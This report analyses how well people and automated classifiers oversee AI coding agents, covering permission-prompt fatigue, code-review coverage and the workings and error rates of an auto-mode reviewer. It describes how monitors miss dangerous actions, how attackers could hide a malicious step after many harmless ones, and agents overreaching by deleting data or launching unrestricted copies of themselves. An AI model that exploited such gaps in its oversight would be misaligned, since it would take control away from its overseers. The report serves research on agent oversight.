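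Manual approval was still the default at the time, and Anthropic notes that part of the rise in auto-approval may just reflect people changing the settings to suit themselves.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% mentioned earlier from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If the two figures are comparable, the share of requests users refused fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. The agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or people may have read the prompts less carefully.

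A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the software not to ask again about a shell command.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that started with the name of a programming language, such as Python. The second rule is almost as broad as the first, because an agent can write a Python program that deletes files or sends data elsewhere and then run it without a prompt. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Nearly half of all users had one of these two rules if the figures cover all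 users, and about a quarter did if they cover only those with a rule.

OpenAI describes similar habits among its own staff. Its coding agent Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and asks for approval only when it needs to go outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Manual approval mode would have shown a person 720 of them (7.2%), which would take six hours to check at 30 seconds each.

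Some users avoid even these prompts by giving Codex full access to the computer. A "sizable minority" at OpenAI had allowed all commands beginning with "python". One settings file let Codex start an unrestricted second copy of itself without asking.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak of the coding tool Cursor, also reports that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. With an automated reviewer, only about 7% of chats now interrupt the user. Neither OpenAI's post nor Cursor's reports how many harmful requests users catch.

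Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer can check every changed line of code and still approve a command that leaks a password. Only 20% said they logged or audited agents' actions, so few would discover a mistaken approval by checking the record.

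The survey relies on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, and participants may differ in what they consider a close review.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Approval rates alone can't measure how well people catch harmful requests, so Anthropic ran an experiment with planted ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

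The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic also found that people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is less certain than the overall result. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers had seen 50 prompts, or whether the vendor randomized the position of the planted command. If the vendor didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

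The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. Some may have thought a dangerous command couldn't do much harm in a test environment. A developer whose own database is at risk might review commands more closely. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and the testers hadn't spent months approving harmless requests from the same agent, as many real users have.

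Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It commissioned the experiment, chose how to present it, and published it to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. A low human score makes that reviewer look better. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that its reviewer stops attacks hidden in text the agent reads.

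Suppose harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, and each one triggers a prompt unless the user has switched prompts off. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and users catch 13.6% of harmful requests in the rest, approval would stop roughly 10% of harmful actions (0.75 × 0.136). Allow-rules would lower that figure. People may catch other harmful actions by watching the agent or checking its work afterwards.

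### Why people approve harmful requests

Approval fatigue should get worse as a reviewer handles more requests in a session. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect the first decision.

Fatigue within a session seems to explain only part of the problem. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, when they had seen few prompts.

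Mitchell and colleagues describe several reasons why even a fresh reviewer might miss harm. An agent's user has to supervise it while doing their own work, and each prompt interrupts that work. People make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and they don't easily switch to slower analysis mid-task. They also lose track of what the system is doing when it rarely needs their help. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

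Prompts also tend to contain too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but whose effect depends on what is in the file. The paper also analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases and faced uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. The reports can't show how often such trouble occurs, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

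Better approval prompts help, at least when people expect trouble. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor, an approved recipient, a file called report.csv, which contains the full invoice data. An ordinary prompt doesn't mention what the file contains. Volunteers who saw ordinary prompts approved 55% of unsafe requests, compared with 24% for a group shown the user's original restriction, the file's history and the combined effect of the steps.

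Volunteers took a median of 33 seconds to judge the fuller prompts, compared with 16 for the ordinary ones. At those speeds, a reviewer could handle about 221 ordinary prompts or 108 fuller ones in an hour. If half the requests were unsafe, the reviewer would stop about 50 of them an hour with ordinary prompts and 41 with fuller ones. For a team that can't keep up with its queue, fuller prompts therefore raise the share of reviewed unsafe requests that are caught, but may not raise the total number caught. Fuller prompts also made volunteers slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

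Fewer approval prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another first wrote rules to allow, forbid or ask about whole categories of actions, such as spending money, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11. The group with rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for the group that reviewed each one.

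The rules did little because most people chose "ask", which only postponed the decision. They usually said yes when asked later, and people had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The study's design can't show why they approved more often than people who saw every action. They may have felt that the rules already protected them.

The catch rates in these experiments differ widely:

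| Who reviewed | Share of requests that were harmful or overreaching | Share of those caught |
|---|---|---|
| Professional testers, ordinary prompts | One planted command per session | 14% |
| People without a software background, approving every action | 39% | About 60% |
| Volunteers, ordinary prompts | 50% | 45% |
| Volunteers, fullest prompts | 50% | 76% |

The experiments used different tasks and different kinds of harm, so the table can't isolate a cause, but a likely one is how often people saw a bad request. Someone who finds a problem in every second or third request has good reason to keep looking, and in the two smaller studies reviewing was the whole task. In ordinary work, harmful requests are much rarer, and people see them while trying to get something else done. The tester experiment is closer to ordinary work in both respects.

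### Could more review make agents less safe?

If attention runs down with each request, asking about harmless actions uses up attention that a harmful one will need later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A program gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and escalates the rest to a person. Sending more actions to the person means the program wrongly allows fewer dangerous ones, but it also tires the reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with this probability:

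reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, number of reviews − C))

C is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before tiring. Up to that point, the reviewer catches everything. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a floor of 20%.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when a person reviews everything |
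|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing everything was less safe than letting the program allow about a third of the actions. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. With C at 25, an attacker who placed one malicious action after 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time if the program escalated 88% of routine actions. If the program escalated only 26%, the attack failed with 50 harmless actions but eventually worked with more.

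Turan states that the fatigue curve is an assumption, and nobody fitted it to data on real people. The result that too much review can be harmful follows directly from that assumption. The figures of 64% and 72% also depend on the actions in the simulation, which Turan chose to be difficult. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as either needing approval or never allowed to run. The safest escalation rate was close to that share, probably not by coincidence. In ordinary work, where few actions are dangerous, the safest rate could be far lower.

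The testers' results support the direction of the curve but not its height:

| Reviewer | Catch rate at the start | Catch rate after 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, C = 10 | 100% | 20% |
| Simulated, C = 25 | 100% | 50% |
| Simulated, C = 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Testers | About 17% | About 5% |

Real people performed worse at the start than the simulated reviewer does at its lowest point. Turan acknowledges that it is optimistic to assume a fresh reviewer is perfect, but the gap between the simulation and real people is large enough to matter for policy.

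At the testers' own catch rates, reviewing only some requests can still catch more harmful ones than reviewing them all. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a session, 10 of them harmful and spread evenly, and a reviewer catches 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 reviewed and 5% after that. Reviewing all 100 catches 1.1 harmful requests on average. If a program instead picks the 40 riskiest requests and these include eight of the harmful ones, the reviewer catches about 1.4 on average, because the catch rate stays at 17% throughout.

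Partial review catches more harmful requests in this example if the program puts at least seven of the 10 in the 40 it picks. If the program does no better than chance, the reviewer catches an average of only 0.7 harmful requests. Even in the best case, more than eight in ten harmful requests go through. Choosing the right number of prompts to review helps much less than raising the chance that a person notices the harm.

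### Watching the agent, or no longer looking

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one than new users and interrupt more often. In Anthropic's interpretation, new users rarely need to step in because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

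Users were also far from passive in independent session logs. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the result after about 46% of prompts, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. The interruption rate stayed stable over the months they studied, though they tracked it by date rather than by each user's experience.

The same behaviour could also mean that many people have stopped checking what their agents do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. If experienced users had switched to a different form of oversight, those who gave their agents more freedom should have added other safeguards. Wu and colleagues tested this and found that developers who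 granted more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. None of the 110 comparisons linked autonomy to the use of a safeguard.

The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic counts them per turn and turns differ in length. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, a prompt set off about five actions for novices and 12 for experts. If turn length differed by the same amount between new and experienced users, new users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would interrupt once per 100 actions. Experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, would interrupt once per 133 actions, which is a lower rate. But that analysis ranks people by their knowledge of the task, not by how long they have used the tool, so the difference in turn length between new and experienced users could be smaller.

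It is also unclear whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Anthropic reports separate trends for auto-approval and interruptions, but not the interruption rate in auto-approved sessions. As users gain experience, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns. If the rate in each kind of session stayed the same and only the mix of sessions changed, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others to produce that rise. If the actual rate in auto-approved sessions is much lower, the changing mix can't explain the whole increase.

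Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on Claude Code data from companies that use Jellyfish's software, comes closer to measuring attention. The user was active less than 30% of the time in 9% of ordinary turns, but in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns. But Jellyfish records activity, so its data can't distinguish a person silently watching the screen from one who has left.

Each interpretation may be right about a different kind of problem. When users interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem to watch whether the job is going well, so they can easily miss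 a security problem that doesn't visibly disrupt it.

In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, users objected about as often in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code as in sessions where they shared the writing. Yet a security scanner found 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the agent-written code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but frequent corrections didn't remove the vulnerabilities.

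A company with session data could test the two interpretations by comparing interruption rates in auto-approved sessions with those in other sessions, following the same users over time so that people who quit don't distort the trend. It could also measure whether interruptions come soon after risky actions or at random. The most informative test would repeat the tester experiment without a prompt. The company would show a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in the running log of an auto-approved session and record how many people stop the agent. If experienced users are watching, they should stop it more often than new users do.

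Anthropic's change of default offers another test. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have started without manual approval, even for first-time users. If removing prompts makes people watch more closely, new users since then should have interrupted more often per action than earlier new users did. The comparison would have to adjust for the automated reviewer, which now blocks some actions that users might have interrupted.

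## Code review at companies and in open source

Review is easier to measure in programming than in most other work that agents do. Platforms such as GitHub record who opened, commented on, and approved each pull request, and when someone merged it into the project's main version. Later fixes to the same code reveal some of the mistakes that reviewers missed. But these records track pull requests rather than individual actions, and an approval doesn't prove that anyone read the change.

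### A company that ordered a doubling of output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

Because the developers started using AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after they started, using colleagues in the same month to adjust for changes that affected everyone. They estimate that AI raised the average developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. Actual output per active developer rose by a factor of 2.1, from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. The rest of the increase came at about the same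 time for all developers, so the researchers can't determine how much of it was due to AI.

The evidence on review is weaker than the evidence on output because it comes from a single company tracked over time, with no comparison group. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%.

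Cheaper inference probably wasn't the main cause of the growth. The company didn't cap its AI budgets, and spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is roughly $19 per pull request, enough to pay a reviewer for 19 minutes at $60 an hour. The study is still useful because a reviewer faces the same problem whether extra work comes from lower prices or a manager's target.

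### Testing the coverage formula

If each reviewer had kept reviewing the same number of pull requests, human coverage would have fallen to about 43% under the coverage formula (89% × 1.5 / 3.1). It fell only to 68%. The table shows where the difference came from, scaled to a starting total of 100 pull requests.

| What a person did | Before | Predicted at a constant pace | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
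| Reviewed it with a written comment | 39 | 59 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 75 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 176 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 | 310 |

The formula comes close to predicting the number of reviews with comments. Nearly all the extra reviews were approvals without comments. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their monthly approvals without comments roughly doubled.

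A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the problems. He and colleagues had no record of how long anyone spent reading, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If a careful review takes time in proportion to length, reviewers working at their old pace could have covered only about 25% of pull requests. They probably gave each line less attention than before.

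Longer hours could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Developers also had far more pull requests of their own to prepare in that time.

The growth in length partly supports Naito's assumption that each item takes longer to review properly as volume rises. But AI tools often write more lines than a task needs, and some of those lines are quick to read.

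Waiting times are better evidence of a shortage of reviewers. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written comment took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That figure rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell. The company recovered its overall speed by sending fewer changes through review with written comments.

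Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in human coverage was deliberate. A shortage of reviewers may have prompted this, but managers may also have concluded that some changes didn't need human review. The target could have contributed too, since it rewarded engineers for merging their own work but not for reviewing other people's.

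### Did the missing reviews matter?

The company's merge rate hardly changed. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, but the number of reverts rose because the total number of pull requests tripled.

One possible explanation is that the reviews people stopped doing had caught few faults. Even before the surge, people had approved about half of all pull requests without comment, so some of those reviews may have been a formality. AI reviewers may also have caught the faults that people would have caught, or newer AI models may have written better code.

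Revert counts may also miss most faults. A developer who finds a bug can repair it with another pull request instead of undoing the original, and AI makes repairs quick to write. In the researchers' model, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the added fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. They identified fixes mainly from pull request titles, and AI tools write titles that are easier to classify, which may account for some of the growth.

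The researchers also found that, in the week after a merge, developers with AI-labelled pull requests were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than developers with other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than especially busy with repairs.

That comparison can suggest whether AI-written code needed more repairs, but not whether the company missed more faults once people reviewed less, because it compares AI-written changes with other changes from the same months, and both were about equally likely to have a human reviewer. The measure is also very coarse. Within a week, 45.5% of pull requests were followed by a bug fix by the same author in the same project, and many of those fixes must have been unrelated to the original change.

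Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, used a finer measure in open-source projects. They looked for later fixes that changed at least one of the same files, then had human annotators and an AI judge decide whether each fix corrected the original change. Within 30 days, 22.9% of merged agent pull requests had a possible fix, but only 4.5%, about a fifth of those, had a confirmed one.

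During the period when agents and people could be compared, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% range of 1.10 to 2.39. At the 2.3% and 3.7% rates, a project that went from 100 human pull requests a month to 310 from agents would have about 11 a month that needed fixing, up from about two.

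He and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of that size. They estimate that AI-labelled pull requests led to 0.3 percentage points more fixes than expected, and their significance test implies a margin of error of about two percentage points. Their results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as they also conclude, but don't rule out a moderate rise in faults.

The open-source result doesn't show that weak review caused the extra fixes either, because agents may have written more faults into their code. The agent that wrote the code also opened about 70% of the fixes to it, so people who use agents may repair small faults that others would have left alone. The data end in mid-2025, and later agents may do better.

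### Open-source projects

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with AI to those that people wrote without it, in the same popular projects over the same period. Of the merged pull requests, 79% of those written with AI had received no review or comment from anyone except the author and AI bots, compared with 20% of those written without AI.

The difference was largest among contributors who had written none of the project's existing code. About 80% of their AI-assisted changes went in without explicit review, according to the paper's abstract, but the counts in its results give 87% (11,817 of 13,618). Projects merged these changes in about four hours on average, compared with almost four days for changes that similar newcomers wrote without AI. One would normally expect reviewers to look more closely at a newcomer's work.

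Gao and colleagues suggest that people may have used AI mainly for easy tasks that needed little discussion. The researchers didn't link accounts belonging to the same person, so some apparent newcomers may have been established developers using a second account.

How the study assigns authorship may matter even more. When an agent opened a pull request from its own account, only about 2% of the merged changes lacked outside feedback, but the study counts the developer who gave the agent its task as an outsider. If the agent works through the developer's account, the study counts the developer as the author, so even their careful reading of the agent's code doesn't count as review. The gap between 2% and 79% could therefore partly reflect whose account the agent used.

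*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of pull requests without review also depends on which projects are sampled. About 61% of agent pull requests in the full sample had no recorded review. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, the share was 29% for agents and 35% for people. These figures count reviews by AI as reviews. The data imply that a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests in those projects and 31% of the people's.

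Some of that human activity consisted of instructions to AI tools, such as requests to fix a failed test, rather than checks on the code. In the same projects, these instructions made up about 26% of people's review comments on agents' pull requests, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people.

Human review of agents' work may also have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged agent pull requests on GitHub. More than half had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14%, the typical share for human work. If a growing number of agent changes were simply overwhelming reviewers, the share without review should have risen.

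Their result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Agent pull requests have a higher rate of independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but a lower rate if the developer counts as the author.

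Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers a smaller and more recent sample of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026. It finds that 44% were not reviewed by any human other than the pull request's author. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of agents.

| Source and sample | What counts as review | Agents' or AI-assisted work without it | Human work without it |
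|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, merged from a person's account | Feedback from someone other than the author | 79% | 20% |
| Gao and colleagues, merged from an agent's account | Feedback from any person | 2% | 20% |
| Duma and colleagues, full sample | Any review, including by AI | 61% | – |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | Any review, including by AI | 29% | 35% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged in mid-2025 | Any human review | Over 50% | About 14% |
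| Agarwal and colleagues, merged in early 2026 | Any human review | Close to 14% | About 14% |
| Amplifying, merged in May and June 2026 | Review by a person other than the author | 44% | – |

Most open-source projects also receive too few agent pull requests for volume to explain the missing reviews. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports on a study by Raida and Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. The median project had one or two in those three months. In 79% of cases, one developer reviewed the agent's code, corrected it and handled the merge, which looks more like a working habit than the result of too many pull requests.

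A shortage of reviewers is more plausible in the few small teams that use agents heavily. In teams that had opened more than 30 agent pull requests, most of those pull requests still had a single reviewer. But a team of one to five people has few others to ask, and Raida and Hou didn't measure whether the single reviewer missed more problems as the number of agent pull requests grew.

### More code, but few more releases

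If review limits how much software people can finish, AI should increase the amount of code much more than the number of finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, then compared their output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

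The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work while the developer supervises; and agents that work unattended. Together, they raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 180%. The first two generations alone raised commits by about 140%, but they raised releases, the versions of a program published for use, by only about 30%. The researchers couldn't isolate the effect of unattended agents on releases.

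| Output | Increase with autocomplete | Further increase with supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Developers using supervised agents changed more than eight times as many lines of code but opened only 1.65 times as many pull requests, so most of the gain disappears before a pull request reaches another reviewer. Developers may have spent much of their time checking the agent's code before opening a pull request. AI tools also tend to write verbose code, which inflates the line count without adding useful work.

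The smaller drop from pull requests to releases could come partly from review by colleagues, testing, design decisions or a team's fixed release schedule. A team that publishes once a month can put three times as many changes into each release without releasing more often. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer describes some of the bottlenecks as technical and mechanical tasks that people have to do because AI isn't good at them.

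To estimate how strongly human work limits output, the researchers fitted a model to the autocomplete results. It treats software production as a series of stages, each combining the output of the previous stage with a fixed amount of human effort. With their estimates, the growth from one stage to the next is:

growth in a stage's output = (0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

A is the factor by which the previous stage's output grows. If the amount of code doubles, the next stage produces only 43% more. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise that stage's output by no more than 59%, because people's effort stays the same.

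The model can't show that review is the bottleneck, because it assumes that every stage needs human input and that, unless a stage is fully automated, an agent's output is useless until a person reviews it. The estimates also come from autocomplete, where developers accept each suggestion themselves. Agents increased the number of files and pull requests by more than the model predicts from their effect on code alone, which suggests they also do some of the work at later stages.

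Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap in app stores. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before the surge and about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase. The share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have had the time or interest to find them, in which case hiring more code reviewers wouldn't help.

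## Automated reviewers

Cheaper inference also makes model checks cheaper. An organisation that can afford a model check on every action today could still afford it after prices fall, however many more actions its agents take. The table adds an automated check to the earlier GPT-6.2 Astra example, assuming the check costs a tenth as much as the action.

| | Current prices | Inference ten times cheaper |
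|---|---|---|
| One action | 8.8 cents | 0.88 cents |
| Action plus automated check | 9.7 cents | 0.97 cents |
| Action plus 30-second human check | 58.8 cents | 50.9 cents |

The cost of an automated review, as a fraction of the cost of the work it checks, depends on how thorough the review is. In an experiment in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model reread another's whole program and wrote a final version, which added 64% to 133% to the cost of writing the program. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides whether riskier actions may run, adds much less. Anthropic describes its overhead as a small number of extra tokens per tool call.

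Such a cheap check can be worth buying even for an organisation that bears little of the harm. In the earlier example of an action worth 20 cents, a 50-cent human check was not worth buying for a deployer that bore only 1 cent of the $1 of expected harm. An automated check that costs 0.1 cents and catches 83% of the harm saves that deployer 0.83 cents. Counting the costs and benefits to everyone, the check turns the action from a loss of 81 cents into a gain of about 2 cents.

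Automated reviewers can still check every agent action however far inference prices fall, as long as checking remains a small part of the cost. The value of this coverage depends on how many harmful actions the reviewers catch.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode allows some actions without checking them. An allow-list covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and users can add narrow rules. Auto mode also allows edits to files inside the project, because people can inspect them later through version control. It ignores any saved rule that would permit almost everything, such as one that allows every command starting with "python", because the most dangerous commands would then never reach the reviewer.

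Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, goes to a model that Anthropic calls the classifier. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-word answer. If the filter allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions need only the filter, and the reasoning check can reuse nearly all of the cached input.

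The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps malicious text on a web page away from the classifier. It also leaves the classifier without some relevant facts. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since added some context, such as whether the destination of an upload is public.

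When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the job. The agent usually does so or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, as when a script runs the agent, the session ends. An agent that doesn't ask could therefore have up to 19 actions blocked in a session without anyone reviewing them.

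### The error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode in March 2026 on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | Fast filter alone | Filter plus reasoning check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
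| Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

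The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the filter, so it could do worse on new ones. The company says auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who carefully reads every prompt.

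In the August 2026 results, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester experiment (89%), while the human testers caught 14%. But those commands were designed to be clearly dangerous. The real cases from March were harder because they looked like reasonable steps towards what the user wanted.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

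Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose 10 sessions in each mode contained serious harm and the systems flagged all of them. If they flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, despite the equal number of harmful sessions. Using a model as the grader may also favour auto mode, because a grader with the same blind spots as the classifier will tend to overlook the actions that the classifier wrongly allowed.

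Determined attackers can get past such checks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### A million checks a day

Suppose an automated reviewer checks a million actions a day, 100 of them dangerous, with the error rates from March. If a person spends two minutes on each false alarm, the results are:

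| | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms | Human time on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million actions, fast filter alone | 7 | 85,000 | 2,833 hours |
| 1 million actions, filter plus reasoning check | 17 | 4,000 | 133 hours |
| 10 million actions, filter plus reasoning check | 170 | 40,000 | 1,333 hours |

At six hours a day, 133 hours is a full day's work for 22 people. Ten times the volume would need 222.

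Asking people to decide on the blocked actions could also make the system less safe. Only 83 of the 4,083 blocked actions are dangerous, or about one in 49. If people caught 14% of those, as the testers did, they would keep about 11 blocked and approve the other 72.

Auto mode mostly avoids this by letting the block stand, so after a false alarm the agent usually has to try again. At 8.8 cents an attempt, 4,000 retries cost about $350, compared with $8,000 for 133 hours of a human reviewer's time. But many blocked actions never reach a person, and neither do the 17 actions that the automated reviewer missed.

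Misses grow in proportion to volume unless something else improves. To keep misses at 17 a day after a tenfold rise in volume, the false negative rate would have to fall from 17% to 1.7%, or agents would have to attempt dangerous actions a tenth as often. Auto mode may add to the volume. Among Anthropic's business customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests, though busier developers may have been quicker to adopt it.

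A human team does worse when there are more actions than it can review. In the earlier example, where the number of actions triples every year, the team of ten missed 6 harmful actions a day at the start and 515 in year three. An automated reviewer that checks everything and misses 17% would miss about 3 a day at the start and 92 in year three.

One way to reduce the errors is to give the reviewer better evidence. The text of a command may not reveal what it will do, as with "python3 setup.py" earlier. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore let the reviewer see a command's effects before deciding.

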